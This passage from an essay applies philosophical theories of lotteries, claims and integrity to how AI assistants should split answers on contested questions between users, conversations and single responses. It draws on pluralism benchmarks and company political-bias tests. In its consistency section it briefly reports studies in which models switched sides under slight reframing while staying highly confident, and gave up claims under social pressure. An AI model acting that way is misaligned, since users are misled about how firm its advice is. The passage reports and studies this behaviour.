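The strength of the reply depends on whether chatbots change opinion on a large scale. The constitution raises this as a possibility, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that it has happened. Anthropic's figures on how people used Claude before the 2026 US midterms show that people raise political subjects with it, but not whether any user's opinion changed. About 0.51% of US conversations were specifically about elections or voting, and the company expected that share to rise as election day approached.

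The size of the effect depends heavily on how many people ask. If everyone asked about car-free streets, always answering A would cut support for B by three percentage points under the assumption above. If one person in a hundred asked, the loss would be 0.03 points, or 30 votes in a city of 100,000 voters. That could decide a very close referendum but would hardly change public debate unless the people who switched persuaded others. A trial showing that one conversation can change one person's mind would be useful, but it would not establish the effect on a whole community. Researchers would need to compare communities whose assistants gave different mixtures of answers, and check months later whether any differences had lasted.

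Even with strong evidence of influence, one company's policy would not be the right thing to judge, because people use several AI systems, as well as newspapers and social media. Suppose two companies share the market, and the one with 70% of the users always answers A while the other always answers B. Each policy has an α of 0, yet the public receives exactly the 70/30 mixture. If both companies switched to a 50/50 policy, each would score better on Kim and colleagues' measure, at 0.71, but the public would no longer receive a proportional mixture.

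## The user's conversation as the unit of fairness

A person who asks an assistant for advice experiences the company's policy only through that one conversation. If the company owes each user fairness in what that user receives, a B supporter who asks once and gets A is not treated more fairly because other users get B.

The B supporter who didn't receive B may still have been treated fairly. People who lose a fair lottery are disappointed, but they usually accept that nobody wronged them. The B supporter had a 30% chance of receiving B, and several philosophers and economists have argued that fairness can require giving people a chance. Their arguments concern kidneys, medicines and votes, so whether they apply here depends largely on how much an AI system's answer has in common with those.

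### A fair shake

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a lottery to attack a famous argument for utilitarianism by John Harsanyi. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, explain the objection using the example of one donated kidney and two patients with the same need, potential benefit and waiting time.

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Patient 1 gets the kidney | Patient 2 gets the kidney |
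| Choose patient 1 | Patient 1 gets the kidney | Patient 1 gets the kidney |

However the coin lands, one patient gets the kidney and the other doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally good. The principle of State Dominance therefore ranks the two rows as equal. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives patient 2 a "fair shake". Harsanyi's argument depends on State Dominance, so anyone who agrees with Diamond must either give up the principle or count the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome.

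Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory in which chances can be valuable in themselves. A 50% chance of a kidney may then be worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney. If that chance is worth 0.6 times as much as a kidney to each of two patients, tossing a coin between them produces a total value of 1.2, compared with 1 for choosing one of them directly.

Diamond's judgment covers ties, in which it is no better for one person to get the good than for the other, so tossing a coin loses nothing. The 70/30 example is not a tie. If each user asks one question, the draw matches the views of 58 users in every 100, while always answering A matches the views of 70. A defender of the draw has to show that giving 30 users a chance is worth 12 fewer matches. It may be, but someone can accept everything Diamond wrote about the kidney and still think it isn't.

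### Claims and second-best fairness

The philosopher John Broome asked when fairness requires a random choice. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he argued that utilitarianism cannot answer this adequately, and in a later paper he based an answer on claims. A person has a claim to a good if someone owes it to them; its being useful to them is not enough. According to Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, the core of the theory is the principle that equal claims should be treated equally.

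Under this principle, when two people have equal claims to one kidney, the fairest option is to give it to nobody, because then both get the same. A lottery is the next fairest, because it gives them equal chances but unequal results. Giving the kidney to one of them without a lottery is the least fair, because both their chances and their results are unequal. A doctor still should not throw the kidney away, because in Broome's theory fairness is one consideration among several, and claims should be satisfied as well as satisfied proportionally. A lottery is the right choice when the benefit of using the good outweighs the unfairness of an unequal result.

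Piller notes that this condition sometimes fails. Two children who cannot agree on a Sunday outing may turn down a coin toss because each would rather stay home than watch the other win.

An AI system that withholds a verdict often does far less harm than a doctor who withholds a kidney. When Claude keeps its opinion on a hot-button political issue to itself, it treats supporters of A and supporters of B the same, and the user loses only a verdict that they can reach without help. On Broome's ranking, a company in that position has little reason to hold a lottery. A lottery becomes attractive only if the user needs a verdict, for instance because an agent has to choose an option before it can finish a task.

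Claims can also be unequal. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory to algorithms that help to ration jobs, benefits and medical care. They take two conditions from it. A stronger claim must bring a better chance, and a weaker claim must still bring some chance. The simplest lottery that meets both is:

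chance of being chosen = strength of the person's claim ÷ total strength of all the claims

Suppose one patient would survive a kidney transplant with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.49, and their claims depend on nothing else. An algorithm that ranks patients always gives the kidney to the first. The weighted lottery gives them 51% and 49% chances of receiving it.

Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objected that such a lottery can be very unfair when some claims are much stronger than others, as when one patient needs a medicine to stay alive and another needs it to save a finger. Jain and colleagues accept this objection and suggest giving some of the goods to the people with the strongest claims and distributing the rest by lottery among people near the cutoff.

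The 70/30 policy resembles the weighted lottery that Jain and colleagues describe, except that a user's chance of hearing their own view depends on how many other people share it rather than on the user's own claim. Holding a less common opinion does not weaken a B supporter's claim to a good answer. If all users have an equal claim to hear their own view, they should have equal chances of hearing it.

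| Policy | Chance that an A supporter receives A | Chance that a B supporter receives B |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% |
| A 70% of the time, B 30% | 70% | 30% |
| A and B equally often | 50% | 50% |
| Whichever view the user holds | 100% | 100% |

The 50/50 policy gives users equal chances, but matching each user's view is better for everyone in the table. When two patients need the same kidney, no option is better for both of them than an equal chance.

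### Drawing a ballot

A defender of proportional chances needs to explain why the number of people on each side should count. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, gives a reason when defending lottery voting, a form of random dictatorship in which one ballot drawn at random decides the outcome. Voters have equal chances of deciding the outcome, though not of getting their way, and Saunders argues that this respects them equally as participants in the decision.

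In one of Saunders's examples, three quarters of a society care only about saving money and a quarter care about beauty and the environment. They face four decisions on things like tree planting and street cleaning. Majority rule gives the larger group all four. Tossing a coin each time would give the smaller group two on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the people. Drawing one ballot at random for each decision gives them one on average. Saunders would ideally want proportional results, but thinks proportional chances are perhaps the best approximation when such results can't be achieved.

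The same choice comes up in a long dispute about rescue. John Taurek suggested tossing a coin when a boat can save either one person or five others, so that everyone has the same chance. T. M. Scanlon objected that a coin toss gives the extra four people no weight, and he would save the five. A weighted lottery lies between these positions and gives the five a five-in-six chance. Saunders finds it more suitable for votes than for rescues, because voters want to count in the decision as well as get their way.

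A minority may still lose every draw. Saunders answers that the minority has given up a claim to proportional results in exchange for proportional chances, and that it has a real possibility of winning each vote. This reply does not depend on the loser taking part in another draw, so it is a better defence of the 70/30 policy for somebody who asks once than any argument that results even out over time.

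Saunders recommends lottery voting only when a persistent minority would otherwise lose every time, the sides have conflicting interests, no option is terrible, and the dispute is not about plain facts. The car-free streets example could meet all of these conditions. But lottery voting also presupposes a group that needs one decision, and when a B supporter receives A in a private conversation, no A supporter benefits.

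The argument about respect also counts against the draw here. A user who has described their situation has already had a say in the only way a conversation allows. If the system then picks an answer according to national opinion, it sets aside what that user said in favour of the views of people who did not ask.

### Is an answer in short supply?

Lotteries are useful when somebody has to go without. *Allocative fairness*, a 2025 survey article, discusses them alongside queues and markets, which have the same purpose. An AI system's answers are not scarce in this way, since giving one person answer B leaves just as many A answers for everybody else.

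Jain and colleagues exclude cases without competing claims from their proposal, and give criminal justice as an example. A court has to judge each defendant on the evidence, and acquitting one person does not use up an acquittal for another, so it would be unfair to draw lots for verdicts. Much of the advice people want from an assistant is closer to a trial than to a transplant list. Someone who asks whether to move an ailing parent into a care home needs an answer that fits the parent, the family and their finances, and knowing what percentage of strangers favour care homes helps very little with that.

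Fairness also depends on what the user has a claim to, which Piller points out Broome's theory leaves open. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient has a stronger claim to scarce treatment than an old one, but if their claim is to medical attention, age makes no difference. Similarly, a user might have a claim to hear their own view or a claim to honest and useful help, neither of which calls for a lottery. The first would require the system to find out what the user thinks, while one answer that explains both views could satisfy the second for A and B supporters alike.

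The case is harder when a user demands a one-word answer, has revealed nothing about their values, and will not answer a question in return. The system then has to fall back on its default, and A and B supporters have conflicting interests in what that default is. Always answering A leaves every B supporter without a chance, which is what Diamond and Broome object to. Jain and colleagues add that when it is uncertain whose claim is stronger, a fixed ranking makes the same people bear the algorithm's mistakes each time.

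However, a complaint about the default is about the deployed policy. For one unknown user, A is the better guess because it matches the user's view 70% of the time, and no lottery can do better without more information. Asking one question would usually help the user more than a lottery would.

### Opposite advice for two sisters

Suppose two sisters separately ask the same assistant, in the same words, whether it would be wrong to move their father into a care home. By chance, it tells one that it would be wrong and the other that it would not. When they compare answers, nobody can give them a reason for the difference. Their complaint is that the system treated identical requests differently on a serious moral question, not that one of them lost, since they may not know which answer they wanted.

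The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a political version of this in *Law's Empire* (1986). A legislature divided over abortion could forbid it to women born in even years and permit it to women born in odd years. Dworkin called such compromises checkerboard laws. Each side gets part of what it wants and might prefer the compromise to losing outright, yet Dworkin expected most people to find it unacceptable. His explanation was that a government should act on one coherent set of principles towards everybody, a requirement he called integrity. A legislature with a checkerboard law has to justify its treatment of some women by a principle that it rejects in its treatment of others. A 70/30 policy on a moral question has the same structure, with a random draw in place of the year of birth.

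Saunders considers integrity as an objection to lottery voting and replies that majority rule can be incoherent too. One majority may want lower taxes, another more money for schools and a third more money for defence, even though the budget allows only two of the three. The example shows that integrity is hard to achieve under any voting system, but it does not make the sisters' answers less arbitrary, because always answering A would at least have treated the sisters alike.

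Saunders also suggests combining decisions that belong together into a single vote. For an AI system, that would mean making one draw for each question and giving all users the result. The sisters would then receive the same advice, but B would have a 70% chance of not appearing at all. If each answer presents only one side, a developer can treat all users alike or give B a proportional share, but not both.

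Saunders also points out that Dworkin's requirement covers matters of principle, not policy. Few people would object on principle if a city closed only some streets to cars. A developer who accepted this distinction could randomize recommendations about street plans but not about abortion or care homes, although users would disagree about whether many questions are matters of principle or policy.

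The comparison with law has limits. A statute binds people, but the sisters can ignore the assistant, and people don't think it unjust when two doctors or two priests give different advice. Jain and colleagues note that even judges disagree with each other about the same case, and with their own past decisions about similar ones. However, two priests who disagree have each made up their own mind, whereas the sisters consulted one system, and neither answer was its considered view of their question.

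Secrecy makes this worse. People who lose a lottery normally know there was one, but users would mistake randomly chosen advice for a judgment about their father unless the assistant explained that it had picked the advice at random in proportion to public opinion. If it did explain, most users would give the advice little weight.

### When an arbitrary decision wrongs someone

Arbitrary treatment is not always a wrong. According to one argument about lending, a bank whose software rejects a good customer for a meaningless reason has made a mistake at its own expense, and the customer has no right to an efficient bank. On this view, the principle that like cases should be treated alike does not help the customer, because people are alike only in relation to some purpose. Two applicants who would both repay are alike for the purpose of making money, so a bank that treats them differently has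 only served its own purpose badly. The bank does wrong the customer if it breaks a promise about how it will decide, or if it discriminates by race or sex, but then the wrong is the broken promise or the discrimination, not the arbitrariness.

This argument works less well for an assistant. A bank may decide on loans with its own profits in mind, but a company that offers advice invites people to rely on it for their own purposes. A financial adviser who tossed a coin between two pension plans would have wronged the client even if both plans turned out well, because the client came for the adviser's judgment. The same criticism applies to random advice on contested questions when the user has given the system enough information to do better.

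Arbitrary decisions become more serious when many organisations make the same ones. Jain and colleagues report that over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, use the same supplier of hiring software. Candidates whom the software underrates may be rejected everywhere. Jain and colleagues measure this with the **systemic exclusion rate**, the share of people whom every decision-maker turns down.

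In their simulations, several decision-makers estimated the same people's claims with small errors, and each could accept a quarter of the people. Each gave half its places to the highest-ranked people and drew lots for the other half among those ranked next. For one typical distribution of claims, this reduced the expected benefit to the decision-makers by about 2%, and it reduced the systemic exclusion rate by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers. On records of unemployed people in Switzerland, where job-search help and training were meant for those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year, a similar lottery made the selection only 0.8% less accurate.

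These results support some randomness when one system has great influence. If every major assistant always answered A, a supporter of B would have nowhere else to go, like the rejected candidate. But the loss is usually smaller, because a user can ask the same assistant for the best case for B, while a candidate cannot get a job by asking again. The exclusion is serious only if the system refuses or argues the case badly, and a developer can correct that for every user who asks without introducing randomness.

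### Adapting to each user

Steerable pluralism takes this further. If a user explains their values and the system answers from them, the answer doesn't depend on a random draw, so no user needs other people's answers to make up for losing one. The mix of answers across the population becomes a by-product of how often each group asks. If 70% of users support A and 30% support B, the answers will split 70/30 when both groups ask equally often, but about 46% will favour B if B supporters ask twice as often as A supporters. Someone who judges fairness by the conversation has no reason to correct that figure, since every user got an answer based on their own values.

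Adapting works best when users state their views themselves. Suppose the system guesses instead, and is right 90% of the time for supporters of either view. Among 100 users, it will recognise 27 of the 30 B supporters but also mistake 7 of the 70 A supporters for B supporters, so about one in five of the people it treats as B supporters will hold A. The problem is much worse for small minorities. If only 5% of users hold a view, about two thirds of the people the system takes to hold it will not.

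Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad categories can stereotype the people they are supposed to represent. A system that answers "as a Catholic" or "as a farmer" still has to choose among the views that Catholics or farmers hold, so the original disagreement recurs within the group. They add that developers perhaps should not let a model adopt some perspectives, such as those behind hate speech, and that any list of acceptable perspectives will be partly subjective.

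Deciding what to put on that list is a collective matter, like choosing a default, because the limits prevent some users from getting the help they want and exist largely to protect other people. One of Saunders's safeguards against extreme minorities is to let courts strike out options that violate people's rights before anyone draws a ballot. A developer could likewise rule out certain adaptations, however popular they are. Saunders also suggests ignoring options with less than about 10% support. That makes sense when the winning option will bind everyone, but it would be a poor rule for private advice. If 2% of parents want to bring up their children without television, their small number is no reason to refuse to help them.

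A lottery between users cannot settle where the limits should be. Suppose 70% of the public would forbid assistants to coach parents in very strict discipline and 30% would allow it. If the system refused 70% of the parents who asked and helped the rest, it would create a checkerboard of its own, subjecting children to different standards at random. The developer needs one rule for everyone. But companies revise their rules, and each revision applies to much the same public. A minority that loses on strict discipline could reasonably ask for its views to get more weight when the company next decides what its assistant may say about diet, religion or schooling.

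## The single response as the unit of fairness

A system that presented both A and B in every answer would not have to draw lots between users or guess what each believes. Someone who asked one question and never came back would be treated as fairly as a daily user. Judging each response separately is also the strictest standard, because every answer must be fair on its own.

### The window of reasonable answers

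Sorensen and colleagues define the standard formally. They call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is merely reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The Overton window for a question x is the set of all reasonable answers:

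W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

The name comes from political science, where it means the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if its response takes in the whole window:

M(x) = W(x)

In the 70/30 example, the Overton window contains A and B, so one response that explains both views achieves Overton pluralism. A reader can check this without seeing any other response. There is no need for a series of responses or a lottery, and nobody has to wait for a later response to have their view represented. No single response can achieve distributional pluralism, because "70% of the time" describes many responses together.

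An Overton-pluralistic response gives the user both views the first time. A user could get much the same result from a 70/30 system by asking repeatedly. After five tries, the chance of having seen both views is 1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵, or about 83%.

Small minorities may still prefer the lottery. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could require a minimum level of support for a view to fall within the window. If the minimum were 10%, a view that 11% of people hold would qualify just as a view that 70% hold would, but a view that 9% hold would never appear. Under a proportional lottery, 9% of the answers would give that view.

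### From one-sided answers to answers with both sides

Early assistants had already moved towards Overton pluralism. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base version of Llama 2, which just continues text, with the version Meta trained as an assistant. They asked both models 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, took five responses to each question, and had GPT-4 label every response "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

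The base model mostly answered yes or no. The assistant gave many more "both" answers, and its five responses to the same question agreed with each other more often. Its responses averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model. Lake and colleagues found little sign that the assistant had lost useful information. Much of the variety that had appeared between the base model's responses now appeared within each of the assistant's, which accounts for some of the loss of distributional pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues reported.

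The experiment used a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. A "both" label is also not always a good sign, because one of the questions, whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, does not warrant a two-sided answer.

### How much of the window models cover

The label also doesn't reveal whether people recognise their own view in the answer. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked them directly. Each of 1,208 Americans took three questions from a set of 60. They wrote down their own opinion, rated from 1 to 5 how well responses from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers used these votes to sort people into groups with similar views. They counted a view as covered if the group that held it gave the response an average rating of at least 4:

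coverage = views covered ÷ all views in the window

A question about gun control produced six views. Suppose a response represented only two of them, the call for stricter laws (supported by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%). Its coverage would be 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the measure weights each view by its share of supporters, so the same response scores about 0.66.

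The models' average coverage was between 0.35 and 0.41. A model that covered just one view per question would have scored about 0.17. In the weighted version, seven of the eight models scored below 0.52, the score for satisfying only the largest group every time. One reason, Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, is that people with the same view do not always agree on whether a response represents it. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures may not apply to current assistants.

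The researchers scored single responses but reported averages over all the questions, and an average lets a good answer make up for a bad one. Suppose every question has four reasonable views. One model covers two of them every time. Another covers all four on a third of the questions and only one on the rest. Both average 0.5, but only the second ever gives a fully fair answer, and it does so a third of the time. Someone who treats the single response as the unit of fairness should therefore want to know how many responses cover every reasonable view.

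In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,200 Reddit threads, split the comments into separate opinions, and checked how many of these opinions a model's response expressed. Responses covered fewer opinions when the user revealed a belief. A user who mentions a belief has not asked to hear only about that belief, so if each response must be fair on its own, the narrower response fails even if the user likes it.

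Other researchers score a whole collection of responses. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a test by Majer and colleagues that starts from the perspectives in book reviews and compares a model's reviews with an equally large sample of human-written ones. A model could do well on this test by writing one-sided reviews, as long as they leaned in different directions.

The verdict on a single response can depend on what the judge looks for. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a judge who asks whether one user would feel that the entire response represents their view often favours a response that takes a side. The paper instead asks whether the response includes at least one perspective that clearly matches the user's. This question suits someone who judges fairness by the response better than the original, which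 suits judging by the conversation.

### How AI companies test for political bias

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair make requests on the same topic from opposing political positions, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. A grading model scores the two responses together for even-handedness. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets bullet points, the pair receives a low score. The grader also checks whether the responses acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses to help. Each conversation ends after one response, and Anthropic averages the results over all the pairs.

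| Model | Even-handedness | Responses that acknowledge opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Three of these models scored at least 94% for even-handedness, although most of their responses did not acknowledge the other side. A model can write an entirely one-sided essay for one policy and still count as even-handed if it writes an equally good essay for the rival policy. In practice, the two essays would usually go to different people. The test therefore examines whether the deployed system would have helped the other side just as well. It involves no lottery, since all users get the side they asked for, and it requires equal quality for both sides however many people support each.

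Judging the pair can also expose unfairness that is hard to see in one response. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, when used as an alternative grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. That response might look fine until someone compared it with the full essay the other side received.

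OpenAI grades responses one at a time. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative wording. A grading model scores each response from 0 (no bias) to 1. Each response is graded on five faults, including "asymmetric coverage", which means leaving out legitimate views when the user has not asked for only one side. OpenAI then combines the scores, and reports that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors.

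The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If 2% were political, up to 0.5% of those, or one in 200, could show signs of bias.

Both companies use models as graders, and balanced prose may be hard for models to grade. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, tested whether models could count the distinct opinions in a passage and identify which side it favoured overall. The models tended to overcount the opinions, and they misread passages that concede a point to the other side.

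### What broadcasting rules count as a series

Rule 5.5 of *Section five due impartiality accuracy*, part of UK regulator Ofcom's Broadcasting Code, also requires television and national radio services to preserve due impartiality on political controversies and current public policy. They can do this within one programme or "over a series of programmes taken as a whole". The programmes in a series must belong to the same service, have an editorial link, deal with the same or related issues within an appropriate period, and aim at a similar audience.

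The code does not cover chatbots, but its conditions are a useful test of whether one answer can balance another:

| Condition | Two answers to the same user | Answers to two strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Same service | Yes | Yes |
| Same or related issues | Yes, if the user returns to the topic | Yes, if both ask about it |
| Appropriate period | Yes, if the answers are close together | Possibly |
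| Editorial link | Yes, if the second answer refers to the first | No |
| Like audience | Yes, it is the same person | No |

Without the audience condition, a channel could broadcast the case for A at eight in the evening and the case for B at three in the morning. Its total output would be balanced, but most people would see only the case for A. The condition makes it likely that people who watched the first programme will also have a chance to watch the second. Some will still miss it, since a like audience need not be identical.

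Two strangers who ask a chatbot about car-free streets may be a like audience in the sense that they are the same age and have similar politics. But treating them as one audience would not serve the purpose of the condition, because each answer reaches only one person and neither can see what the other received. A single user's conversation can meet all five conditions, so the broadcasting rules would allow a chatbot to present A in one answer and B in the next if it made the connection clear.

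The courts have rejected attempts to judge fairness across a wider range of programmes. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, argued that its programmes should be judged against a dominant narrative in other media. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the court said that the duty falls on whoever provides the service, so other broadcasters' output does not count. RT's own output counted only if it belonged to the same series. In the Court of Appeal's judgment, Vos (2021) agreed, according to the law firm Wiggin, that a broadcaster cannot rely on programmes that are neither linked nor adjacent to the one in question.

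By the same reasoning, an AI company could not excuse a one-sided answer by pointing to a rival's assistant, even if the two assistants together gave the public a proportional mix of views.

British law is looser for local radio, where it only forbids giving one view undue prominence across a station's whole output. This is closer to judging the deployed policy. This standard makes some sense for a station because regular listeners hear much of what it broadcasts, but a chatbot user sees almost none of the system's answers.

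Context also affects how much balance the rules require. Ofcom's *Guidance notes section five* (2025) explains that audiences would not normally expect the same approach in a historical drama as in a serious documentary on a current controversy. Users likewise expect one side when they ask for a persuasive essay, and a sensible standard for single responses would allow a one-sided answer.

### False balance

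A response can also include too much. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window can lead to false balance, in which a weak view appears to be as well supported as a strong one. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with a second measure:

validity = reasonable views in the response ÷ all views in the response

A response on car-free streets that presents A, B and a conspiracy theory about the council would score a perfect 1 for coverage but only 2/3 for validity.

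Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each view has. For the 70/30 question, this would tell the user how opinion divides without making anyone's answer depend on a random draw. But the figures would have to be right. Reviewers of Mundada and colleagues' paper noted its finding that models are poor at judging which opinions are popular. A model that could look up a recent survey would be more likely to give accurate figures.

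Researchers also have to decide what counts as a separate view. Suppose some B supporters worry about shops and others about access for disabled people. If researchers count these as two views, a response that presents only A covers a third of the window instead of half, although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting views by their support avoids this problem, but a response can then score well while leaving out small groups.

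The Overton window may also vary from place to place. Wu and Bodhwani classified 38 uses of the three kinds of pluralism in earlier research. Only four concerned Overton pluralism, and none of those defined a separate window for a country or social group, so there is little evidence on how a model should answer when a view is mainstream in one country and marginal in another.

Covering the window does not determine how much space each view should get. A response with nine paragraphs on A and one on B might satisfy the definition, but B's supporters could still object. The developer could give the views equal space, or give A 70% of it, following the logarithmic measure. The dispute over proportional shares remains, now about space within a response, but every user can read both sides.

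### Short answers and single actions

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that short answers may require a different idea of pluralism. If a user insists on one word, the system could reply "disputed", which takes no side but is little use to someone who wants a recommendation. Voice assistants have a milder form of this problem, because few people want to listen to six views on gun control.

Actions are even harder to make fair than written responses, because an agent cannot both accept a job offer and decline it the way a paragraph can include two opposing arguments. Asking the user first is usually fairest when the decision is the user's own. If the agent has to act without asking, someone has to choose a rule for deciding between the options. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into a single target can be useful when a system must choose an action.

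Some actions can be divided. An agent distributing a charity's £1,000 budget can give £700 to one cause and £300 to another, so one action can give both groups of donors their share. But if the agent must hire one of two caterers for the charity's annual dinner, one group will be disappointed, and only later decisions for the same people can make up for it.

### Voting on tokens, sentences or paragraphs

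A response is a series of smaller choices, so we can look for proportional shares inside it. Peters imagines several language models writing one text together. Each model might represent a different person or ethical theory, with a weight that reflects how much influence it should have. At each step, every model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and "approves" those above a threshold. A proportional rule such as Phragmén's selects one token to add to the text, and the models vote again based on the extended text.

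Peters points out that choosing the unit of voting is difficult. If models vote on each token, those with more weight can overrule one with less weight mid-sentence, so it may never complete an idea.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose a model for A has a weight of 7, a model for B has a weight of 3, and each word is one token. Both models approve the opening words "Car-free streets". The next three words are contested:

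| Contested word | A's choice | B's choice | Winner under Phragmén's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | make | hurt | make |
| 2 | shopping | deliveries | shopping |
| 3 | easier | harder | harder |

A has won two of the three contested words, but the resulting sentence, "Car-free streets make shopping harder," supports B. Words differ greatly in how much they affect a sentence's meaning, so a side that gets its fair share of the words may still have too little influence over what the sentence means.

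Voting on whole sentences or paragraphs would let each model finish its point. If the 70/30 models wrote ten sentences by this method and disagreed about all of them, A would get seven and B three. But Peters notes that two models would rarely propose exactly the same sentence, even when they agreed, and that small differences in wording would make their proposals look like rivals. The vote would then miss much of their common ground.

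The text so far also influences how the models vote. Peters gives the example of a model instructed to use as many emojis as possible. If it loses hundreds of votes in a row, it may read the plain text and stop proposing emojis, because adding one would look inconsistent. Housemates who like westerns still like them after watching three comedies, but a model that loses early may start to vote with the majority. The minority could then get less than its share. Peters does not know how large this effect would be.

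Tokens are too small to be a unit of fairness, because readers care about what the whole text tells them. The response is the smallest unit that can set out a disagreement. Proportional voting inside a response is more promising when several people must accept the same text. Peters suggests using it to draft compromise documents for committees, with one model for each member. All the members would be bound by the finished document, so winning one paragraph could make up for losing another.

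## Consistency for each user against proportionality across the population

A system that can't fit both views into one answer has to vary its answers to give each view its share, but the person asking may want consistent answers. If the system makes a new 70/30 random draw for each response, someone who asks twice about car-free streets has a 42% chance of getting opposite recommendations (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

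**Per-user consistency** means that a user gets compatible answers to the same or related questions over time. Compatible answers can differ in wording and detail, but a person could act on both.

### Conversations, histories and rewordings

Consistency within a conversation matters most for planning. Suppose a café owner asks whether to back car-free streets, then asks for a letter to the council, a delivery schedule and a budget. If the system draws a new position for each answer, it may write a letter supporting the scheme and a budget that sets aside money to fight it.

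Consistency across a user's history matters more for trust. If the café owner asks again a month later and gets the opposite advice, although nothing has changed, they have reason to doubt both answers. A system that varies its answers between users can avoid this only if it can recognise the owner.

Consistency across rewordings makes a system accountable. A system with a consistent position would answer yes to one of these questions and no to the other: "Should the city close these streets to cars?" and "Should the city keep these streets open to cars?" If its position changes with the phrasing, users and regulators can't tell what that position is. Two people who ask the same thing in different words may also get different advice for no good reason.

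Variety is more useful when the user wants a range of options, such as names for a baby or arguments to prepare for in a debate. Someone who asks "what else could I do?" is asking for a different answer. Consistency is also worth little if the first answer was wrong, or if the user has since mentioned something that should change it.

### How stable models' positions are

In recent tests, models often changed their position on a political issue when the question was asked differently. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues questioned nine models on 24 issues, including Kashmir and the role of religion in politics (*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, 2026). They asked each question directly, added an argument against the model's first answer, gave arguments for both sides, reversed the question, and translated it into local languages. The model's position stayed the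 same under every method in 118 of 216 model-issue pairs (about 55%). Grok-3-mini changed its position on five issues and Mistral-7B on 19.

Translation had the largest effect. In disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to support the country whose language the question was in. If this happened with the Aegean islands, Greek speakers would tend to hear Greece's case and Turkish speakers Turkey's, although neither group had told the system its views.

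Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, used posts by politicians from 23 countries. A model answered five multiple-choice questions about each post, replied to it, and quoted it with a comment. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed in 73% of 2,000 cases. All three methods gave the same position in only 48.9% of those cases. The much newer GPT-5.6 Luna showed stable support or opposition for 21 of 100 posts from Russia's ruling party and 44 of 100 from the Russian opposition.

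These figures exaggerate how often models reverse themselves, because many of the disagreements are between taking a side and staying neutral. Osman and colleagues checked 30 inconsistent cases by hand, covering 90 results, and found 22 results in which the model had agreed or disagreed only weakly. They also found three errors by the model that classified the answers. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma was more consistent than the 12-billion one.

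*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values that models express in short answers and in long ones. Tests that use one-word answers may therefore reveal little about the advice people get in ordinary conversations.

*The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 1,180 conversations, models with web search often changed sides within a conversation when the user slightly reframed a question. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence stayed above 85% even when it switched sides, so a user would have had little warning.

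Some changes of position are reasonable, however, because an adviser who never responded to a good argument would be consistent but not very useful. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of long conversations between people and models, step-by-step reasoning by the person changed the model's response 41% of the time. Both people and models changed their positions less as the conversation went on, and mostly kept them after about 20 turns.

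Newer models also seem less likely to give in to pressure. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that every model tested in autumn 2025 eventually abandoned basic claims under pressure. Newer flagship models often kept to those claims despite rewording and social pressure. But a model that keeps to basic claims may still change its position on questions where reasonable people disagree, such as car-free streets.

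### Who gets which view

A 70/30 mixture can give anywhere from 40% to 100% of users their own view, depending on who receives the B answers. In a group of 100 users who each ask once, if x of the 30 B answers reach B supporters, the other 30 − x go to A supporters, and the number of users who receive their own view is:

x + (70 − (30 − x)) = 40 + 2x

The table breaks the results down by group and adds a system that always answers A.

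| Assignment | A supporters who get A | B supporters who get B | All users who get their own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching each user's view | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Independent draws | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Worst mismatch | 57% | 0% | 40% |
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 70% |

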